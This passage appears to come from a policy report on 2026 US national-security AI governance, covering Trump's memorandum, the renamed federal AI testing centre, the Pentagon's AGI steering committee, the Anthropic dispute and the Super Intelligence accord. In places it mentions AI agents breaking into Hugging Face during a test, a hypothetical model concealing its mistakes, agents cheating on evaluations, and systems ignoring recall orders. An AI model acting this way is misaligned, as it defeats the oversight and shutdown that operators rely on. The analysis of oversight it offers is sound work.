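In his most unusual instruction, Trump requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The background is a dispute with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous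 weapons, and that a federal judge later called this "Orwellian". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links the clause directly to that dispute, according to a summary by Fudan University.

Commanders have good reason to want such a clause, because people could die if a planning tool stopped working during an operation. But developers are often the first to discover that a model is misbehaving. If a company learned that a model it had supplied to a military logistics network was concealing its own mistakes, Trump's clause would require the company to get official approval before correcting the model or switching it off. Approval could take minutes if the government had prepared for such a request, or days if it had not. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, but the term does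 not appear in any of its public orders.

Without a nuclear clause, there is no longer a public instruction from the president, applying across the national security agencies, to keep a human in the loop on nuclear weapons. This does not mean that Trump has authorised machines to launch them. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review made the same commitment, and in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The classified annex may also cover the subject.

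Trump's approach to theft is more practical than Biden's. He told the NSA and others to help willing companies with threat intelligence, staff vetting and data centre security. He also singled out "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers to gain much of its ability without stealing the weights. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) gave the protection of models and data centres nearly as much prominence as the push for adoption.

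Trump's White House also set requirements for control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Steerability is close to what researchers call alignment. Agencies must prioritise research on both. This is arguably a clearer technical standard than Biden's for AI that the government uses.

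Trump's memorandum leaves a gap in the oversight of what companies do with models before anyone buys them. It gives nobody the task of checking whether an unreleased model acts maliciously on its own or can build dangerous successors. Five weeks after he signed it, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A requirement that government systems be controllable would not have covered those agents.

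This is partly because Trump had dealt with pre-release testing three days earlier, in a separate executive order on advanced AI security. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directs agencies to develop a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to require a licence or government clearance for new models.

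Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

### One testing centre, three names

The AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, under Biden, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and technical standards body. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. The institute also ran a joint test with its British counterpart, according to NIST.

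In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had served for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported his remarks but described the centre's main role as more or less unchanged. It would still test models, write guidance and deal with industry.

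Some of the change was substantive, however. Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Biden's list had also included "system autonomy". The centre also gained the diplomatic task of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A worrying result from its own tests of American models could make foreign rules harder to argue against.

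In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of these areas covers models that their developers cannot control.

The centre got its third name after the government decided in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists nearly the same duties as in 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI". Despite the name, the centre has no specific duty to study superintelligence.

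The phrase "such as" allows the centre to study autonomy if its leaders choose, and the Hugging Face break-in has demonstrated the risk. The centre has done some relevant work. Its research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and NIST has announced a document on preparing for incidents during model training and testing.

### How the centre tests models

The centre can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

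Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which is the right way to measure what a model can do. A released model may refuse to help design a pathogen, and a tester who sees only the refusal learns little about whether the model could help. That underlying ability matters if a thief later copies the weights or a user finds a way past the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests on classified premises.

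The centre can report its findings to a developer, but it cannot order changes or delay a release. It also has no permanent basis in law, so a commerce secretary could close or redirect it without asking Congress. In June 2026 the House of Representatives' science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

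The centre receives only about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. An opinion article, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts the British budget at about £66 million a year, which gives a similar ratio. The gap may grow, since the British government announced a further £120 million for its institute in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

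The $10 million in the comparison excludes what the NSA and the Energy Department spend on testing, for which they have their own experts and laboratories. But those agencies specialise in cyber attack and nuclear weapons, so it is not obvious that either will study autonomy and loss of control if the civilian centre cannot afford to.

### Who controls the results

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, took the job and lost it four days later. He had given up shares in Anthropic and moved across the country to take the post, but White House officials reportedly disliked his connection with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

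In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes a dispute inside the administration. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to play a larger part in evaluations. Other officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The White House adviser David Sacks warned that zealous testing by anyone could slow the release of new models. The article also notes that the AI threats section of Trump's memorandum mentions security officials but not the centre. Trump did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary, who had a long list of tasks under Biden.

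The ban on publishing was apparently not complete, since the centre's page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the ban was first reported. Publishing the weaknesses of a Chinese model fits the administration's aims better than publishing those of an American one. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports on AI safety had stopped.

In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally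 to a White House office.

### The case for the change, and the reply

Trump's officials justify moving away from Biden's approach by arguing that Biden's memorandum "burdened American AI adoption", a charge that Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) calls debatable. In his own memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for making the armed forces depend on single suppliers, while rivals deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight.

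The complaint about bureaucracy has some basis. Biden's framework required agencies to assess and test each high-impact use, seek an independent review where practicable and keep monitoring the use afterwards, which takes staff and time. But the administration has not published evidence of how many projects these rules delayed or how many bad ones they stopped. The complaint about single suppliers is sound, but it has little to do with safety rules, because an agency can buy from several companies and still test every product.

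*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, argues that Trump pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. The loss of the nine public prohibitions supports this view. Trump requires agencies to obey the law and the constitution, which they had to do anyway. Biden's list was more useful to officials and contractors because it turned general principles into specific, recognisable prohibitions, such as a ban on inferring a person's religion from a face scan.

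The critics' main concern about the testing centre is its independence. They fear that White House officials could soften or withhold findings that are awkward for the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The concern is reasonable, since Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing and is now one of the two officials its senior staff are due to report to.

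A detailed public report on how well a model attacks networks could, however, help criminals choose their tools. Supporters of the move also argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and that a warning that reaches the White House on the day of the test may do more good than a careful report published two months later. The government could accept both arguments and still publish how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate, while keeping the methods of attack secret.

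OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, even though the centre tests its models. A company may prefer a technical body it knows to security agencies that could delay a launch.

Some members of Congress want to go further than either president. In November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require reviews of AI models before release. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the release could go ahead. The NSA would check whether a model could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would give an American agency real power over frontier models for the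 first time, but mainly to address misuse by people.

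## The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Neither Biden's memorandum nor Trump's mentioned AGI, but Congress has written it into law. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must plan for AI more advanced than any that now exists and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

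Congress treats the annual authorisation act as essential to pass, so members attach many other measures to it. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed this way.

### Thirteen senior officials

The U.S. Congress reserved thirteen seats on the committee for specific officials. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members are the second-in-command of each armed service and of the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries (for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget), and the chief digital and AI officer. No seat is reserved for an independent scientist, but the secretary of defence can add people from elsewhere in the department and from "innovation centers", which may let in some academics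 or company staff.

Seats on the committee go with offices, so some of its members are known. In 2026 Steve Feinberg has been deputy secretary. Emil Michael has been the Pentagon's technology chief and also has a leading role on the White House's new AI task force, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump AI task force leaders to meet on Thursday, vice chair says*. Cameron Stanley is the chief digital and AI officer. In November the Pentagon renamed his office the "Super Intelligence Office", but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that its mission stayed the same.

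The committee's two chairs already have a large say over autonomous weapons. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes the approval procedure under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. Three officials must approve a new system before its development and three before its use, and the vice chairman is one of them both times. The deputy secretary can waive the requirements for an "urgent military need". The under secretary for policy must also approve at both stages but has no guaranteed seat on the committee, which is odd because the committee has to write policy on human control.

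The committee can formulate policy, but Congress did not authorise it to inspect a company's model or stop a project. It has no staff or budget of its own, so it must rely for both on offices that have other duties.

### How Congress changed the bill

The committee began with U.S. *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), in which Mike Rounds called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". He defined AGI loosely, distinguishing it from "narrow artificial intelligence systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains".

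Since Congress dropped the definition, commentators have had to use their own. Kraus described AGI as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, which is nearly the same as the strict one used by Britain's data protection regulator. The committee can adopt either definition or write its own.

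Congress kept the thirteen offices, two chairs and deadlines that Rounds had proposed for the committee, including its closure on 31 December 2027. It added a requirement that the committee meet at least once every three months, and dropped his request that it consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees as ways to pay for AGI.

The largest change was in the treatment of risk. Rounds asked for a strategy for adopting AGI with "ethical and policy guardrails", but did not specify what the guardrails should achieve. Congress asked for a strategy for "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight", with guardrails that must preserve appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse. The committee must also consider whether people can override the AI.

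A word count of the duties in each text gives a rough measure of the shift:

| Kind of duty | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting AI progress | 61 words (35%) | 93 words (24%) |
| Watching rivals and countering their AI | 47 words (27%) | 76 words (20%) |
| Adoption, its effects and its cost | 60 words (34%) | 79 words (21%) |
| Guardrails and human override | 6 words (3%) | 69 words (18%) |
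| Clauses that combine adoption and risk | None | 66 words (17%) |
| Total | 174 words | 383 words |

Some of the sorting is debatable. A 24-word item on infrastructure counts as forecasting here, but moving it would make adoption the largest category in section 1535. Congress took AGI out of the committee's name, but under any sorting it gave the committee much more to do about risk.

The wording on risk is still weak in places. The committee has to maintain human decision-making only "to the extent practical". On override, it has to assess the effects on commanders, but it doesn't have to require an off switch in every system. Neither text mentions extinction or an AI system that resists its operators.

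Congress also wrote the guardrails clause to cover "advanced or general purpose" AI, without using the term AGI. This wording may be useful because ordinary chatbots are general-purpose systems, so the committee can propose limits on tools that soldiers use today without first deciding whether AGI has arrived.

### No public sign of a meeting

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had created the committee on time or whether the committee had met, and nothing appears to have settled the matter since. This absence is weak evidence of neglect, because Congress did not require the department to announce either event. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent" in early March, but that was before the deadline for creating it.

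Even if the committee started on time, on 1 April, it would hold only three or four meetings before its report is due, unless it met more often than the law requires. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later. They also point out that the committee will exist for eleven months after it reports, with nothing specific to deliver. It could use those months to get its policies adopted across the department, but Congress would probably have to press it to do so.

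On 3 March Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. In his letter, published by his office as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he suggested six areas of study, all of which concern China.

Some of Banks's questions also matter for safety. He asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, and whether that could give one country a lasting lead. He also asked how Chinese leaders think about the risks of AGI, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese AI project from its power use, cooling or chip flows. The same detection methods could help two governments verify an agreement to limit AI. But Banks did not ask how the Pentagon would keep control of its own systems, and a committee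 that followed his list closely could overlook the guardrails in its mandate.

### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

Hegseth set the department's direction in his AI Acceleration Strategy of 9 January 2026, twelve weeks before the committee was due to be set up. The strategy's aim is an "AI-first" fighting force. Kraus quotes its central judgement that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also set up a Barrier Removal Board to deal with anything that slowed the work.

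Hegseth's judgement is reasonable for many uses of AI. An assistant that sometimes writes a poor summary does little damage, and delaying it by a year could waste a lot of staff time. The judgement is much harder to defend for an agent that can act on a targeting network, where one misjudged goal could kill people before anyone intervened. The committee would need to separate such cases, but he ranked the two risks for the whole department more than a year before the committee's report was due. Congress took a less settled view in section 1513 of the same act, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risk when it sets security requirements for AI contractors.

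Adoption has been fast. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports Stanley's claim that up to two million people a week now use GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used AI before. According to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, two captains lead a task force that works to spread the platform's use and places technical experts inside operational units.

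The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The office may have hired more people since.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) created a second body with firmer tasks. By June 2027, a team led by the chief digital and AI officer must write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models. The department then has until January 2028 to assess all its major systems. It must also brief Congress within 30 days of each milestone, a duty the steering committee does not have.

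This team will deal with AI that is already in wide use. A "major" system needs at least 500 users a year, and systems that exist only for research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the Pentagon's most powerful systems may have very few users. Excluding systems under test is also awkward after the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents got out during an evaluation. The steering committee could take responsibility for such cases, since its mandate covers AI beyond anything now in use.

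### A home for AGI risk or a planning cell

*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the committee as "high-level institutional infrastructure" for monitoring and governing transformative AI. There is a fair case for this view, since Congress named two chairs, set a date and required a public, unclassified report, while Britain's defence ministry made no one in particular responsible for its promise on existential risks. The Pentagon has also used similar committees to spur work on autonomous systems and software modernisation.

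The opposing view is that the committee will mainly plan for faster adoption. Its members run the services that want AI and the offices that buy it, and the law requires them to work out what resources and goals adoption will need. Stanley said in September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" when asked about calls to slow AI development. Troy Meink, the air force secretary, called the AI race one the United States cannot lose, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian article that draws on Politico. In the same article, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, argued that a runaway AI could damage the Pentagon as it could any other organisation, and that the department was good at assessing risks but had so far avoided assessing this one.

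Spending plans also point towards adoption. The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The steering committee has no money of its own. Congress may never provide much of the $46 billion, because it is part of a special $350 billion request for which the House's budget plan allows only $60 billion. But even a small part of it would far exceed the cost of a good secretariat for the committee.

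The text of the law supports the view that the committee exists to address AGI risk better than the department's conduct does, and for now it looks more likely that the main purpose is to plan adoption. The two purposes overlap to some extent, since a general who plans to rely on a very capable system has good reason to ask whether anyone can switch it off. The report due in January should help to show which purpose took priority. An adoption plan would cover computing power, staff and budgets. A committee that took AGI risk seriously would also have to state when the Pentagon should stop using a system and which official could order a shutdown across all the services. It could put the sensitive details in the classified annex that Congress allowed.

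### The dispute with Anthropic

Meanwhile the Pentagon has been arguing with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over the company's guardrails on autonomous weapons. The two fell out over contract terms in February 2026. Feinberg and Michael attended a contentious meeting with the company that month, according to AIChief's *Meet the Pentagon's AI Insiders*, which relays a newsletter from The Verge. The department responded in March by labelling the company a supply chain risk, meaning a possible danger to military systems. A federal judge later criticised this response.

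The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deploying a weapon, which may then operate by itself. A supplier that forbids the use of its model in such weapons therefore has a stricter policy than the Pentagon.

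The strongest argument for the department is that Congress and the president should decide how the country fights, because they answer to voters for it and companies do not. If every supplier could add its own conditions, a commander might have to check several contracts before using a weapon that the law and the department's policy both allow. A company could also change its conditions later, for commercial reasons or under pressure from its staff.

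Anthropic's position is based partly on the limits of the technology. A developer has seen its model fail in ways the buyer may not have, and may reasonably decide that the model is too unreliable to choose targets. The first argument also depends on the department's policy staying in place, but the deputy secretary can waive that policy, and Trump has ordered a new version. Limits written into a contract would still apply if the policy were loosened.

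Calling Anthropic a supply chain risk is harder to justify than refusing its terms. The department can replace an unwilling supplier, but the label suggests that the supplier's products are a threat. The department might reply that Anthropic's models could reach military systems through other contractors, with the same restrictions. That would be a reason to require contractors to disclose which models they use, and perhaps to have a substitute ready, but it does not show that the models are unsafe.

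By May, the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies for classified work, including operational planning and more precise targeting, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported. The list included SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection, but not Anthropic.

With that many companies willing to sell, one company's refusal can do little to limit military AI. It may keep the company out of work it thinks is wrong, or delay the department for a few months. A lasting limit has to come from the department's own rules or from Congress.

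### The fiscal 2027 bills

Congress has drafted such limits for the next defence act, but the act was not yet law in mid-November 2026. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different version in June, and the full Senate has not taken it up since a procedural vote failed in July. Staff from the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise.

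The Senate version has the more detailed rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would turn the policy requirement for appropriate human judgement into law and spell out much of what that involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After a mistaken strike, those records would help investigators find out why the software chose the target, which the people who approved the strike may not know.

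The bill would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be its most useful provision for addressing the long-term risk. If a drone ignores a recall order during an exercise, it may hurt nobody, and other units may never hear of it. But from ten such cases in one file, the steering committee would learn something about how well people can override AI.

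The Senate text would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is narrower than Biden's rule, which also required a person to be involved in informing the president's decision. Under the Senate text, the military could still use AI to assess whether an attack was under way. The ban also omits nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed covering in a separate bill. But because the ban would be a statute, a later president could not cancel it by memorandum, the way Trump cancelled Biden's rule.

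The Senate bill still would not be an obstacle to autonomous weapons. The senators urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and they would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. They assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A detailed standard will achieve little if the office lacks the engineers to test systems against it.

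The House asks for less. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The two drafts also contain provisions on reporting AI incidents, using AI agents at scale and competition between suppliers. Neither Basumallik and colleagues nor the Arms Control Association mentions any change to the steering committee.

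If the negotiators fail, both bills expire on 3 January 2027 and the work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. That might not hurt the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, because they are largely based on a bill introduced by Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. The steering committee's report is due four weeks after the new Congress meets, which would leave members of Congress eleven months to question the committee's chairs before it closes.

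## The White House's Super Intelligence Force

While Congress waited for the Pentagon's report on AGI, Donald Trump took three steps on AI in less than a week. On 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and signed a voluntary safety accord with leaders of six companies. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. None of these steps gave the government new powers over AI companies, though the accord committed the six to outside audits of their safety controls.

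### A new name for the same technology

Trump used the name "Super Intelligence" at the UN General Assembly on 22 September and complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He issued the order a week later, and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints it in full. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law allows, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

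The order does not change the scope of the law. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same definition as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. In a federal report, the term therefore includes a program that sorts job applications.

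Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump reused an existing technical term. American officials who want to discuss superintelligence in the older sense must now explain that they do not mean the software used in their own offices. Trump's order refers to "limitless opportunities" but does not mention the older sense or any danger from AI.

Hindustan Times reports that one aim of the new name is to counter a backlash against AI over jobs and electricity prices, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. The order places no duties on private companies and carries no penalties. According to Arnold & Porter, however, Trump wrote on 8 October that the White House considered anyone who still used the old term to be "THE ENEMY".

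Trump's order gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and to assess whether it should modify, widen or replace the existing definition of AI. The proposal was due on 28 November. There is no public sign that Kratsios delivered it, but the order did not require him to publish it, so he may have delivered it privately. The definition could eventually become law, but only if Congress enacted it.

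Mondaq expects a new definition to affect laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act and those that authorise federal research and standards work on AI. If Congress limited the term to the most capable systems, ordinary programs might fall outside laws written for AI. A narrow definition could also give the government a legal threshold for extra precautions, which it now lacks. But Trump asked for wording that reflects the capabilities described at the start of his order, where he wrote that AI systems "amplify human ingenuity" and unlock new forms of creativity. Testers would probably struggle to measure a model against that description.

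On the day of the deadline, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would probably require a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

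### The accord's four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which lets the government's testing centre examine its models, did not sign it.

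Much of the text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
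- An internal team. Staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator. An independent party makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- A board committee. An independent committee of the company's directors oversees the process, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

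The clause on hacking comes closest to addressing loss of control. Infosecurity Magazine connects it to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, so three of the six signatories promised to prevent something their own models had already done. The clause also covers training, so it applies to the unreleased models that Trump's June memorandum left out. A company that followed the accord would have to watch for another incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

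The four layers do not set a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model, or require the company to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards instead. Until they agree, two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same controls, and a company could favour the one with the easier test.

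By early December the companies had set deadlines for some of their promises. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, they met American officials and promised to create the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House said the companies wanted the independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess compliance with the accord. These deadlines are useful because outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor.

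### If a company breaks its promise

The accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Existing law might still give it some force. Arnold & Porter's lawyers warn that regulators or private parties could accuse a signatory of unfair or deceptive practices if it breaks its public commitments. The SEC could also act against a publicly traded company if the gap between its promise and its conduct amounted to a material misrepresentation to investors.

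Such a case would be easiest to bring if it concerned a simple factual claim. For example, a court could quickly establish whether a company that announced it had an outside auditor actually had one. A dispute over whether the company's controls were "robust" would be much harder to win, because the accord does not define the word and the company would hold the best evidence.

The accord could also affect companies that did not sign it. Customers might write the four layers into their contracts, insurers might ask about them, and a court might treat them as evidence of reasonable care. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. All this would take years, and much of it depends on someone first suffering a loss and suing.

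### Who sits on the Force

The Super Intelligence Force brings together officials who already have other jobs. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names the chair and three vice chairs from press reports of its charter. Their offices have very different responsibilities:

| Leader | Government post | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the president |
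| Andrew Ferguson, vice chair | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Enforces consumer protection and competition law |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering | Runs the Pentagon's technology policy |
| Scott Kupor, vice chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Manages federal personnel policy |

Vice President J. D. Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The outside participants include David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

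Judging by their usual jobs, the group's leaders lean towards defence. The chair's job is to find out what foreign powers are doing, and Michael's is to get better technology to the armed forces. Michael also sits on the Pentagon's AGI committee and took part in its dispute with Anthropic, one of the companies whose promises the Force now has to assess. None of the leaders named so far is an AI scientist or comes from the government's testing centre. Of their four offices, only Ferguson's commission ordinarily takes companies to court for misleading the public.

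According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton became intelligence director only in August 2026, after decades in company law and financial regulation. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions. He therefore knows how a regulator checks companies that don't want oversight, but the Force gives him none of the SEC's powers.

The White House has released little about the Force, and what is known of its charter comes from press reports. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the count began with the announcement, the report would be due on 1 February 2027. It is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The Force will also look at dangers to finance, energy, transport, farming, the emergency services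 and the water supply.

Mint's opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* quotes another of Clayton's tasks, drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". "Enabled" most naturally means that a person or a state uses AI to do harm. The phrase could be read more broadly to include an AI system that escapes its operators' control, but the published accounts of the charter don't mention loss of control or extinction.

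Press accounts mention no budget for the Force and no power to inspect models or delay releases. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Force is to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Trump can extend its term or hand its functions to an agency. By early December it had apparently published no findings, and its most visible result was the companies' timetable for the accord.

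The Justice Department created its own, more conventional Super Intelligence Task Force by a memorandum of 13 October. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's national security division. They will coordinate investigations, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance on prosecuting crimes that involve AI. The memorandum lists the expected culprits as foreign states, international criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud. The task force therefore deals with misuse, but it can draw on prosecutors, which the Force cannot do by itself.

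### The argument for being first

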